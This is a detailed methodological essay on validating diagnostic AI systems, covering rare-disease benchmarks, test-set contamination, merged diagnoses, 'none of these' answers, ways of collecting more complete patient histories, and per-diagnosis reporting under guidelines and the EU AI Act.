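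In the tree, men have anaemia if their haemoglobin is below 13 grams per decilitre. The test counted one model's answer of "no anaemia" as wrong for some men whose haemoglobin averaged 12.98. Muyama and colleagues point out that doctors usually don't diagnose anaemia in someone so close to the limit.

The missing values are also artificial because they occur at random, unlike many in hospital records. Muyama and colleagues acknowledge that not testing on real patients is a significant limitation.

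The same circularity would affect ONE. An evaluator might test it on schwannoma by inventing a patient who has the most typical answer, according to ONE, in every field. Each of those answers has a fitness value of 1 after rescaling, so the weighted average is also 1, the highest possible score. Barring a tie, ONE would suggest schwannoma even if its description of the disease were completely wrong. Generated patients are still useful for finding programming errors, such as a diagnosis that the software can never reach.

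Having a language model write patient histories doesn't solve the shortage of cases for rare diagnoses. The model draws on published descriptions of each disease, and if the system under test uses a similar model, both may contain the same errors about it.

### Tests of AI on rare diseases

Recent evaluations of AI on rare diseases use most of these sources, and the results depend heavily on which one. This table shows how often DeepRare ranked the right disease first when it received only a list of the patient's symptoms and findings. The last column is the language model inside it, DeepSeek-V3, working alone:

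| Set (cases) | Where the cases come from | DeepRare | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (40) | Published literature | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| LIRICAL (370) | Published literature | 56.0% | 33.2% |
| DDD (2,283) | Database of genes and diseases | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| RAMEDIS (624) | Uploaded by researchers | 72.6% | 40.1% |
| MyGene2 (146) | Data-sharing site for families and doctors | 72.6% | 20.8% |
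| HMS (88) | Outpatient clinic in Hannover | 57.0% | 42.1% |
| Xinhua (975) | Hospital in Shanghai | 58.3% | 42.4% |
| MIMIC (1,875) | Hospital in Boston | 29.2% | 14.6% |

Zhao and colleagues report an average of 57.2% across the seven public sets, which exclude Xinhua. This average gives the 40 cases in MME as much total weight as the 2,283 in DDD. If every case is weighted equally, the average is 43.7%. Neither average predicts DeepRare's accuracy in a particular clinic, and the row for the most similar source is a better guide.

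The DDD set has 2,283 cases for 2,150 diseases and was built from a database that links genes to diseases. Its entries are probably closer to descriptions of diseases than to patient records.

DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 64.4% of 163 Xinhua patients, against an average of 54.6% for five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. The physicians could use search engines but not AI. The team had started with 200 patients and dropped those whose notes the physicians thought contained too little information. DeepRare and the physicians worked from the same extracted list of findings, and the physicians could not question the patients. DeepRare was better than these physicians at interpreting such a list, which is only part of a consultation.

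*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were still less accurate than traditional software at diagnosing rare diseases. DeepRare has since beaten one of the traditional tools, Exomiser, which it uses as a component. Given symptoms and genetic data for 168 Xinhua patients, DeepRare was right for 69.1% and Exomiser for 55.9%.

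In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that most tests use tidy case studies or find patients by diagnostic codes. Searching by code misses many patients because more than half of the diseases in Orphanet, a European catalogue of rare diseases, have no direct match in the coding system that hospitals use. The team instead searched the notes of 1,000 patients from the same Boston hospital. Software flagged 223 patients as having a rare disease, and at least three of four medical students agreed for 145 of them. The best of five freely available models ranked the right disease first in 20.3% of cases and in its top ten in 40.1%.

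Those models are no longer the strongest, and the task differed from a doctor's. The patients averaged 128 findings each, compared with 10 in DeepRare's version of the Boston data, so the model had to pick the relevant ones out of a long list. Some of the rare diseases may also have been old diagnoses unrelated to the hospital stay. But the findings came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after making the diagnosis, so the task should have been easier.

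### Cases the system may have seen

A language model's training data may include the case reports used to validate it. The model may then reproduce the published diagnosis instead of inferring it from the details of the case.

*MMRareBench* (2026) removes the title, abstract and conclusion of each case report. In its diagnostic questions, it also hides the figure captions and replaces the name of the disease and its synonyms with a marker. Automated checks then reject about 30% of the candidate questions, some for remaining leaks and some for technical faults. These steps take the answer out of the question, but a model that has read the original report may still recognize the patient from the other details.

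A better check uses reports published after the model's training data ended. *LiveClin* (2026) builds its test from new case reports and keeps two private sets of 140 questions, drawn from reports published in July and August 2025. If a model does much better on older reports than on new ones of similar difficulty, it has probably memorized some of the older ones. Such sets go out of date, since the training data for models trained in 2026 may include reports from 2025.

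Physicians classed 84% of the *LiveClin* cases as rare. The models did about as well on these as on the rest, so the team concludes that having so many rare diseases hardly affects the results. However, a report on a common disease usually gets published because something about the patient was unusual, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary patients.

A system can also look up the answer during the test. DeepRare searches the web and PubMed, the main database of medical papers, so it could find the report a test case came from. It also searches its own bank of 67,795 past cases, from which the team removed exact copies of the test cases but not similar ones. Searching the case bank raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 2.5% to 62.5% on the MME set but left it at 47.7% on the Hannover patients.

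Looking up similar patients is a legitimate way to make a diagnosis, and doctors do it too, but it depends on the case bank having a similar case, which it often won't for a rare disease. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases were not in the bank. It ranked the right disease first for 37.3% of them, compared with 58.3% for the whole Xinhua set. Validators should use the lower figure to estimate how such a system will handle a disease missing from its bank.

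Further training on labelled cases can cause similar problems. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), it improved models' results on cases like those in the training data but often worsened them on patients from elsewhere, including a group with rare diseases from Xinhua. This suggests that the models had memorized which symptoms went with which disease in the training data.

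### Merging diagnoses

If no source provides enough cases, a validator can merge several rare diagnoses into one class. This makes sense when the doctor's next step would be the same for each. For example, schwannoma and central lesions both call for a brain scan, and together they account for 155 patients in the Helsinki set.

Merging two diseases into one class can hide a failure on the one with fewer cases. In cross-validation, ONE found 63.4% of the schwannomas and 37.5% of the central lesions, or 59% of the merged class. The vote among the five most similar patients found 75.6% and 5.6%, or 65% of the merged class. Both merged figures would be somewhat higher if confusing the two diseases counted as correct. The vote scored higher on the merged class even though it missed nearly all the central lesions. The validator should therefore choose the classes before seeing any scores and publish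 the count for each original diagnosis next to the merged result.

In some cases, symptoms alone can't distinguish the diseases. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was not among DeepRare's first five suggestions. In 77 of them, DeepRare had found the right clinical category but could not tell apart similar-looking diseases with different genetic causes. A merged class such as "one of these syndromes, needs a genetic test" would be a fair target for a system that receives only symptoms.

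### Letting the system answer "none of these"

A system that must always choose a diagnosis from its list will be wrong for every patient whose disease is not on it. Test sets usually leave such patients out, as the Tampere team did with 57 people. Counting all 57 as errors would have lowered the accuracy of the five-patient vote in Tampere from 51% to 42%.

Training data can also prevent a model from answering that the patient has a disease outside its list. The rule-based program behind *DDXPlus* covers 440 diseases, and its lists of possible diagnoses included an average of 1.8 diseases from outside the 49 chosen for the dataset. Fansi Tchango and colleagues considered putting these into an "other" category, but deleted them and rescaled the remaining probabilities. A model trained on this data never learns that the patient may have something else. DeepRare has a similar limit. When its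 check rules out every disease on its list, it searches further and repeats the process until at least one is left.

In the anaemia set, "inconclusive" means "not enough information", which is different from "none of these". ONE's bounds could separate the two. If every disease's highest possible score is low, no answers to the blank questions would make any of them fit, so "none of these" is reasonable. If the range for the leading disease is wide, the doctor should fill in the blanks first.

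To test the answer "none of these", the evaluator needs patients with diseases that the system doesn't cover, such as some of the 57 from Tampere. Removing a disease from the system creates more such patients. For example, the evaluator could delete ONE's description of traumatic vertigo and count how many of the 73 Helsinki patients with that disease get "none of these". Repeating this for each disease would turn all 1,030 patients into test cases. The evaluator also has to count how often patients with a disease the system covers get "none of these", because a system that always gave that answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

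## Collecting more complete histories

Extra cases of a rare disease don't help much if their histories are as incomplete as the rest. A team that plans its validation in advance can collect more complete histories. It can question patients by computer before the visit, give clinicians templates or mandatory fields, prompt them while they write, or extract answers from free text afterwards.

### Questionnaires before the visit

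Roemer, Wilhelmi and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary*, tested the first option on 43 German patients at increased risk of an inflammatory rheumatic disease. Some were new patients at rheumatology clinics, and others had psoriasis or back pain. Twenty-two patients, chosen at random, received a link to an online questionnaire of 10 to 42 questions, depending on the clinic. The software turned their answers into a summary that the doctor could copy into the notes. A reviewer who did not know which patients had received the link then counted how many checklist items appeared in each note.

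Median completeness was 100% with the questionnaire and 46.9% with usual care. A score near 100% was almost guaranteed with the questionnaire, because the checklist came from the same items and doctors pasted the summary almost word for word into all 22 notes. Usual-care completeness was 75% in rheumatology, 46.9% in dermatology and 10% in orthopaedics, so a trial with more rheumatology patients would have found a smaller gap.

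More complete histories are also not necessarily accurate. Nobody checked whether the patients' answers were right, and pasting a summary copies any mistakes into the doctor's note. A later audit that compares the note with the patient's answers would not reveal these mistakes, because the note repeats those answers. Teams that use such summaries should ask doctors to correct the key answers and store both the original and corrected versions.

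The time and expense were modest. Patients took roughly 5 minutes to fill in the questionnaire in dermatology, 10 in orthopaedics and 15 in rheumatology, although the team did not time them systematically. The software cost from €79 a month plus tax. Of the 43 patients, 41 said they would fill one in before future visits. But everyone in the trial had an email address, a suitable device and good German, and physicians returned only six evaluations.

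### Whether tablet histories can rule out heart problems

The CLEOS interviews in Stockholm, which were more complete than the doctors' records, have also had a harder test, against patients' outcomes. Of the 1,000 patients with chest pain, 72 had a major cardiac event within 30 days, meaning a heart attack, unstable angina or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Deaths from heart disease would also have counted, but there were none.

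Brandberg, Schierenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of computerized self-reported medical history taking and HEAR score*, tried to identify low-risk patients without using a blood test. They used the HEAR score, the HEART score without troponin, and could calculate it for 666 patients. Of the 191 who scored below 2, two had an event (1.0%). A cut-off of 3 would have classed 339 patients as low risk, but five of them had an event (1.5%).

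The patients' descriptions of their pain helped predict events. Each extra point for a suspicious history multiplied the odds of an event by about 2.4, after adjustment for age, electrocardiogram and risk factors. Only age had a stronger effect, at about 2.8.

In 2026, Brandberg and colleagues tested four scores that include troponin. One was D-HEART, the hospital's version of HEART, which adds a rule based on repeated troponin tests. This table shows how many patients each score wrongly classed as low risk, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the published counts:

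| Score | Patients with a usable score | Classed as low risk | Of these, had an event | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-MACS | 838 | 286 | 2 (0.7%) | 0.1–2.5% |
| D-HEART | 751 | 416 | 4 (1.0%) | 0.3–2.4% |
| EDACS | 744 | 346 | 4 (1.2%) | 0.3–2.9% |
| HEART | 727 | 406 | 6 (1.5%) | 0.5–3.2% |

A common safety limit is a miss rate below 1%. T-MACS and D-HEART narrowly met it and the other two did not, but every confidence interval extends well above 2%, so the study is too imprecise to show whether any of the scores is safe enough. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 low-risk patients with no events.

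The doctors did well by comparison. Of the 462 patients they sent home from the emergency department, two (0.4%) had an event. Following D-HEART instead would have avoided 89 of the 528 admissions but missed two more events. Brandberg and colleagues call the 89 a theoretical maximum, because hospitals also admit patients for other reasons. T-MACS would have added 91 admissions without changing the number of missed events.

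I think tablet histories are good enough to calculate these scores, since the results are close to those published for histories taken by doctors. The HEART score detected 91% of events, compared with 96% in a pooled analysis of 25 earlier studies, and the difference could be due to chance. These results are not yet enough to show that doctors can safely send patients home based on tablet histories.

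The results also leave out patients who did not get far enough in the interview to receive a score. In the 2024 analysis, the 334 patients without a HEAR score had 23 of the 72 events. Their event rate (6.9%) was about the same as that of patients with a score (7.4%), so the excluded patients were not only healthy ones. They were older than the rest, but in the 2026 analysis the patients without a usable score were younger, probably because the 2026 scores followed the lenient standard described earlier, which older patients meet more easily.

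The main drawback of CLEOS is the time it takes. According to *Use of Self-Reported Computerized Medical History Taking for Acute Chest Pain*, patients needed a median of 23 minutes to answer the questions for the HEART score and 64 minutes for the whole interview, not counting long pauses. Patients spent about four hours in the department on average, so many could do this while waiting. But only 148 of 500 finished, mostly because the others were discharged or got tired.

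The questions whose answers a system uses should therefore come first. The interview has 14 modules, and 82% of patients completed the first, 68% the second and 58% the third. Neurology is the tenth, so a system that needed the neurology answers would have had them for between 30% and 58% of patients.

### Templates and mandatory fields

Templates leave the questioning to the doctor but list what to record. Lorenzetti, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department*, reviewed 19 studies from a search up to March 2015. Seven compared paper templates with blank charts, and the reviewers counted three of these as clearly positive and four as mixed.

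In the most convincing study, a printed form for children's admissions at a British hospital raised the average number of core details in the notes from 17.6 to 24 out of 25. The notes also got shorter, from 184 words to 144.

The other two positive results need checking against the original papers, because the review's table seems to contain copying errors. It gives identical results, including patient counts, for a form for obstetric and gynaecological problems and a study of emailed feedback on intensive-care records. Its entry for a psychiatric form repeats several figures from a study of a reminder stamp at a children's hospital. The psychiatric form's own result is a rise in the median quality score from 18 to 33 out of 100, which is still low.

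The mixed results show that a template can shift clinicians' attention between parts of the record as well as increase it. A form for head and spine injuries improved the recording of medical history but reduced the recording of treatment plans. The only randomized trial measured treatment time and billing, so it provides little evidence about completeness. Most of the studies had weak designs, such as before-and-after comparisons without a control group.

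Requiring doctors to use a form may work better than encouraging them to. At one children's emergency department, teaching and reminders made no significant difference to asthma notes, but recording of 8 of 19 items improved once the form was mandatory. Feedback can also help. In a British study of head injuries, the share of charts with a coma score rose from 40% to 80% after doctors first received feedback on their own records, and later reached 90%.

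Electronic records can require a value in a field before the user can continue. Golburean, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text*, found these mandatory fields in the surgical department of a Norwegian university hospital. They observed 12 physicians for about 44 hours and interviewed 10 after the hospital had changed its record system. They suggest that physicians short of time may click through quickly to get to the next screen, but they did not measure how often this happened.

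Comparing answers before and after a field becomes mandatory can help reveal whether the new answers are reliable. Suppose that beforehand 20% of patients have "yes", 50% have "no" and 30% have a blank. If the blank patients were like the others, about 29% of all patients should have "yes" afterwards, the same share as among those with recorded answers (20 of 70). If the result is instead 20% "yes" and 80% "no", either the blanks had always meant "no" or doctors are choosing "no" to get past the screen. The field is 100% complete either way, and only a second source, such as the patient, can show which explanation is right.

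### Structured entry or free text

Structured entry helps validation because every patient gets the same question, a "no" is recorded explicitly, and the system can use the answer without anyone having to interpret it. The Norwegian physicians also liked it when it saved them work. For example, details that surgeons entered before an operation appeared automatically in the report afterwards, so they didn't have to retype them.

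Most of the physicians still preferred free text where they could use it, with good reason. It was faster, and a well-written note gave them a better overview of a patient than a list of codes. One physician could not code the location of a deep fatty lump, which a surgeon might need to know, so they wrote it in the notes. Templates for unusual procedures also made physicians record irrelevant details.

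A structured list that only some people fill in can be worse than no list. One new system had lists for current problems and past illnesses, but many physicians kept writing these in their notes. One physician said that patients could look healthy in the lists although their old records showed many illnesses. Other physicians then stopped trusting the lists, which gives them less reason to keep the lists up to date.

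For a validation, I would use structured fields only for the answers the system needs, have the patient fill in as many as possible, and record the rest as free text. This limits the work for doctors and preserves details the form's designers didn't anticipate.

### Extracting answers from free text

If the notes are the only source, software can turn them into fields. It has to sort each symptom into present, absent or not mentioned. Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, tested this on Dutch family doctors' notes for 2,000 patients with a chest infection. People had already labelled the notes by hand:

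| Symptom | Present | Absent | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 75.4% | 1.4% | 23.2% |
| Fever | 25.1% | 33.2% | 41.7% |
| Shortness of breath | 39.1% | 12.3% | 48.6% |
| Chest pain | 10.6% | 4.1% | 85.3% |
| Chills | 4.6% | 0.3% | 95.1% |
| Confusion | 1.0% | 2.1% | 96.9% |

The table shows corrected "not mentioned" shares for fever and shortness of breath because the paper's printed values, 61.7% and 58.6%, are inconsistent with its other figures.

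Doctors wrote down the absence of fever more often than its presence, but they almost never wrote that a patient had no cough. A missing mention therefore means different things for different symptoms. The table also shows that even perfect extraction software would leave chest pain blank for 85% of these patients.

The best model, trained on 1,600 labelled notes, had an average F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. Here it is averaged over the three possible answers. Scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 and were lower for rarely recorded symptoms such as chills and confusion. Only about six of the 2,000 notes recorded that a patient had no chills, too few to train or test the model on.

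Overall accuracy would hide this weakness. Software that always answered "not mentioned" for chills would be right for 95% of patients, but its F1 score would be only 0.32.

Labelling is the main burden, since Spiero and colleagues estimate that training needs at least 800 labelled notes. When they also adapted the same models to follow written instructions with a few examples, F1 fell to 0.08. Those were small models not designed for this, so the result is weak evidence about the large language models of 2026. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (2025) also found that a trained model did better than methods without task-specific training.

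Larger language models handle context better than keyword searches. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2026), on urinary infections from catheters, explains that keyword rules fail on negation, timing, uncertainty and synonyms. The study used GPT-4o for the notes but a simple rule for fever, since the record already held temperatures as numbers. Bai, Cui and Finkelstein (2026), in *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, name invented findings and over-inference as remaining problems. A model would be over-inferring if, for example, it recorded a fever because the patient took paracetamol.

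The instructions can also exclude negative findings. The prompt in *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (2025) specifies a list of up to ten current symptoms, leaving out any the patient denies. This may be fine for grouping patients by symptoms, as that study did, but in a test set, a patient who denied having a fever would look the same as one whose notes never mentioned fever.

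A safer prompt would name each field, ask for "present", "absent" or "not mentioned", and require the sentence from the note that supports the answer. Software can then check that the sentence is in the note. People should label a sample of notes to measure the errors for each of the three answers separately, and include extra notes that contain denials, because these are rare. The system should use the same extraction method in the clinic as in the test.

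### Prompts during the visit

Software can also check the record as the clinician writes it, when they can still ask the patient questions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician moved on from a key field, GPT-4o reviewed the record so far. The clinician then saw a green tick, a yellow bell, or a red pop-up that they had to acknowledge. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to get these alerts, while the tool ran without showing alerts to the rest.

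Clinicians with the alerts made 32% fewer history-taking errors during the main seven weeks of the study. The published figures imply that the share of visits with such errors fell from about 28% to 19%. After adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the reduction was 25%.

The physicians who judged these errors saw only the written record. They scored the depth and appropriateness of the history and examination from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. A clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would seem to have taken a better history. This may explain part of the result, because notes at the end of the study were about 600 characters with the alerts and 490 without.

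The scoring was also rather subjective. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits and agreed only weakly on whether the history contained an error (kappa 0.26). Ratings by two language models showed a larger reduction in these errors, about 46%, but the models may be biased towards the kind of notes that a similar model encourages. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

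The alerts took up clinicians' time, and visits lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with them compared with 13.0 without. In early testing, missing history set off so many red alerts that Penda loosened the threshold, because acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change how they document too drastically. A validation team that wants complete histories would have to accept more interruptions or limit the alerts to a few core fields.

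Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then tested the tool in a randomized trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the notes comprehensive were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference. The better notes did not measurably benefit patients, but they may still make better test data.

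Prompts could also distort a test set. A clinician who sees a suggested diagnosis while writing may record the symptoms that fit it and leave out others. During data collection, the prompting tool should only point out missing answers, and the system under test should run without showing clinicians its output, as AI Consult did for the comparison group.

### Setting up the collection

Whichever method a team chooses, a few practices keep the data usable. They are best done in this order:

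1. Give each question separate answers for "no", "don't know" and "not asked", and make "not asked" the starting value. If the form starts at "no", a doctor who skips the question records a symptom as absent.
2. Use the same version at every site, with the same wording, answer options and order. The German pilot used a different questionnaire in each type of clinic, so a system tested on all of its patients could rely only on the questions they shared.
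3. Log every change to the form or the software, with the date and the site, and store the version number in each patient's record. In the Kenyan study, the field for the patient's main complaint was missing from April 10, 2025. The researchers had to leave the last nine days out of their analysis of history taking.
4. Pilot the form at each site, with perhaps 50 patients. Measure how long it takes, find the questions at which people stop, and check some answers with a second source. Then drop the fields that nobody uses, except those that would reveal a dangerous disease. If the form changes after the pilot, leave the pilot patients out of the test set.

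## Reporting which diagnoses were validated

Some diagnoses will have far more cases than others, however carefully a team collects its data. If a report gives only one accuracy figure for the whole system, a hospital can't tell which of the system's suggestions have been tested.

### One row per diagnosis

The report should begin with the facts that apply to every result: the version of the system, the clinics the patients came from, the moment at which the system gives its answer, what it does with blank fields, and whether an answer counts as right only when it comes first. After that, a table can give each diagnosis its own row. Here are three rows for ONE, using its first suggestion:

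| Diagnosis | Cases and source | Decisive fields filled in (Helsinki) | Sensitivity (95% interval) | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign positional vertigo | Helsinki 173, Tampere 80 | Frequency of attacks: about 97% | Helsinki 27% (21–34%), Tampere 1% (0–7%) | ONE misses most cases, so doctors should not use it to look for this disease |
| Vestibular schwannoma | Helsinki 131, Tampere 0 | Hearing in the right ear: 98% at 2,000 Hz, 15% at 4,000 Hz | Helsinki 63% (54–72%) | ONE finds more than half of the tumours in Helsinki, and nobody has tested it on them in Tampere |
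| Sudden deafness | Helsinki 47, Tampere 0 | How hearing loss began: 85% | Helsinki 66% (51–79%) | As for schwannoma, with a less certain figure |

The Helsinki figures come from cross-validation, so they estimate how well ONE performs on other patients from the same hospital. The intervals are exact but calculated from rounded counts. They account only for chance, not for the reference diagnosis being based partly on the patient's own answers.

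The first row shows that a diagnosis can have plenty of cases and well-filled fields but still a poor result. The last column must therefore depend on sensitivity as well as the number of cases. The claim should be based on the lower end of the interval, not the middle. If a hospital wanted a system that finds at least 90% of cases, so that doctors could rule a disease out with it, ONE would fail in all three rows, because even the upper ends of the intervals are below 80%.

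A full report would add completeness for Tampere and the number of false alarms for each diagnosis. It would also put each row into words for the instructions. For schwannoma, the instructions could say, "In patients referred to Helsinki University Central Hospital, the first suggestion was correct for 83 of 131 patients with this tumour. Do not use a different suggestion as a reason to skip a scan."

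The table needs a row for every disease that ONE can suggest, even if neither set has a case of it, because readers will otherwise assume that the table is complete.

### Diagnoses with too few cases or none

A team has three main options for a diagnosis that it can't validate with its test set. It can leave the diagnosis out of the intended use (the maker's statement of what the system is for), have the system report that it can't judge that diagnosis, or release the system with the diagnosis included and collect cases while doctors use it.

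**Leaving the diagnosis out** gives the clearest claim, because nobody has to defend a sensitivity based on two patients and a hospital buying the system knows what it covers. But doctors will still use the system on patients who have the disease. If the developers deleted schwannoma from ONE, it would still give a patient with the tumour a first suggestion, perhaps Menière's disease, which also damages hearing, and the doctor might stop investigating.

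Leaving out difficult diagnoses raises overall accuracy, so the report should list the omitted diseases next to the accuracy figure. Removing a disease from the claim but keeping it in the software is worse than keeping it in both or removing it from both, because doctors then see suggestions that the maker doesn't vouch for.

**Having the system say that it can't judge** better protects patients whose condition it doesn't cover, if it can recognize them. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients with vertigo, 10 of whom have a tumour that the system doesn't cover. If the system declines to answer for 60% of the tumour patients and 10% of everyone else, the doctor has to assess 6 tumour patients and 99 others without its help. The other 4 tumour patients get a wrong diagnosis.

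The 60% figure is hard to establish because the team has no cases of the missing disease to test on. Deleting a known disease from the system, as described earlier, gives an estimate, but the missing disease may be easier or harder to notice than the deleted one. A fixed warning on every screen needs no such test, but doctors will soon stop reading it.

Releasing the system under monitoring may be the only way to get enough cases of a rare diagnosis. At the Helsinki rate, one hospital would take about 30 years to see 59 patients with benign recurrent vertigo, and ten hospitals of that size would take about three.

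The ethical objection is that patients carry the risk while the evidence comes in. There is also a statistical problem, because the cases that the system misses are the ones that nobody finds. Suppose 100 patients have a schwannoma and the system suggests it for 60, who all get a scan. Of the 40 it misses, doctors scan 10 anyway:

| | Has the tumour | Clinic finds the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| System suggested it | 60 | 60 |
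| System did not | 40 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |

The clinic would report 86%. To correct this figure, it could scan a random tenth of the patients for whom the system did not suggest a tumour. If it found 4 tumours, it would estimate that there were about 40 among all such patients, although an estimate from 4 cases is rough. Where scans are too expensive, the clinic can contact every patient after a year or check a cancer or tumour register.

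The monitoring plan should also define when to withdraw a diagnosis from the system. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% will find five or fewer of the first ten cases only about 3% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to do so. The plan needs an end date and a named person who reads the results, or the trial period will become normal use.

The choice should depend on how much harm a missed case would do. For a tumour or a stroke, the safest course is to leave the diagnosis out, tell doctors which symptoms call for a scan whatever the system suggests, and run the untested part without showing its output. For benign recurrent vertigo, where a wrong suggestion usually does less harm, an open release with monitoring is easier to justify.

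### What the reporting guidelines ask

Four sets of guidelines cover this kind of study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reports on prediction models. Under it, reports should state how much data was missing, how the researchers handled it, and whether the patients represent those the model is for. They should also give the model's performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. One of the last items is especially useful here because it covers how users should handle poor or unavailable input data once the model is in use.

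PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people judging someone else's study. It has 18 questions on evaluating a model, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The original PROBAST already included questions on whether all predictors are available when the model would be used, whether the outcome's definition includes any predictors, and whether the analysis handled missing data appropriately. Answering the first two would reveal much of the label leakage described earlier.

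STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and adds or changes 18 items in the older STARD checklist, mainly on data sets, the AI system itself, and bias and fairness. The older items include how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other conditions were present in patients without it. Readers need both to judge whether the sensitivity and specificity will be similar at another clinic.

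The STANDING Together recommendations, published at the end of 2024, cover which patients are represented in the data. Eighteen of the 29 are for people who document data sets, and 11 are for people who use them. The recommendations ask for a description of how well the data represent groups of patients, for instance by age, sex or ethnicity, and of any missing groups or information. They also ask users of the data to choose in advance the groups who might be at risk of harm, and to report how well the system performs for each.

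In these guidelines, a subgroup usually means a group of people, and most items are written for a single outcome. An evaluator could follow them with "correct diagnosis" as the outcome and never mention that the best method on the Helsinki data found one in 50 central lesions. Evaluators of a system with nine diagnoses should therefore answer the items on case numbers, missing data and performance separately for each diagnosis, as the table does.

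### Measuring the quality of the test set

Guidelines recommend that researchers describe their data but don't specify how to measure its quality. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) tried to establish which aspects of quality to measure. They selected 62 of 2,362 studies, collected 383 different terms for aspects of data quality, and merged them into 15 dimensions. These form five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. Researchers use the framework to judge a data set against one known purpose, so the same records could be good enough for one system and not for another. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues wrote it for training data, but most of its dimensions also apply to test sets.

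The framework contains no measurements. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) provides 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions that can mostly be expressed in numbers. It lists 26 dimensions in the framework, compared with 15 in the earlier paper, presumably because it includes some subdimensions. Each metric has a card with its definition, range, requirements and pitfalls. For each dimension, a decision tree leads from questions about the data, such as whether a ground truth exists, to suitable metrics.

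Several of the 14 dimensions match the defects in clinical records:

| Defect | Dimensions | What they would catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent recording | Syntactic consistency, homogeneity | Sex entered as M or F at one site and as 0 or 1 at another | A tidy entry that is wrong |
| Over-specified form | Completeness, granularity | Fields that most patients leave blank | Whether a blank means "no" |
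| Fields that reveal the diagnosis | Informative missingness, feature importance | Alcohol use, which is blank mainly for schwannoma patients | Hints in written notes |
| Rare and absent classes | Target class balance, dataset size | Twenty patients with benign recurrent vertigo | Whether those patients are typical |

The first gap is the hardest to close because, as Becker and colleagues note, most accuracy metrics need repeated measurements or a reference for comparison. For a patient's history, that means asking the patient again.

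The result also depends on which data the metric is applied to. Completeness over the 94 Helsinki fields is 90%, even though the hearing result is missing for 85% of schwannoma patients. Varpa used the diagnosis to help fill the blanks. On the filled data, completeness would be 100% and no informative missingness would remain, so the version that leaks the diagnosis would score better. Evaluators should run these metrics on the data as recorded, separately for each diagnosis.

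Even a suitable metric can overlook an absent class. One way to compare the mix of diagnoses in a test set with the expected mix is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the Metric Hub's card on entropy lists as a related metric. With *t* for the share of a diagnosis *c* in Tampere and *h* for its share in Helsinki, it is

$$D(T\,\|\,H)=\sum_{c} t_c\,\ln\frac{t_c}{h_c}$$

A value of 0 means the two mixes are identical. The five diagnoses without a Tampere patient have *t* = 0, so they add nothing to the sum, which is 0.41. A set that contained all nine diagnoses in unusual proportions could have the same value. Swapping the two sets puts the zeros in the denominator and makes the result infinite. Counting the cases of each diagnosis shows which ones are missing faster than either calculation.

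The metrics also have no general pass marks. Becker and colleagues urge users to record why they chose each metric and any threshold, which a validation report could do in an appendix. They warn against judging data by how well a model performs on it, since adding rare cases can lower overall performance while making the system more useful.

### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it normally does for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

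The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data sets to suit the system's purpose, to be "sufficiently representative", and to have as few errors and gaps as possible. They must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system, so data from hospital patients alone would be weak support for a system meant for general practice. Developers must identify gaps in the data and say how they can address them. Several data sets can meet the requirements together, so a second hospital can supply cases of a diagnosis that the first one lacks.

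The Act uses "validation data" to mean the data developers use to tune a system, and "testing data" to mean the data for the independent check that most medical researchers call validation. This matters for rule-based systems because Article 10 applies only to the testing data of systems that learn nothing from data. ONE would fall under this rule if it used the specialists' weights, but if its weights were learned from patients, its training data would have to meet the requirements too.

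The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also cover performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the test data. The article doesn't mention separate results for each diagnosis, but the table would be a direct way to provide this information.

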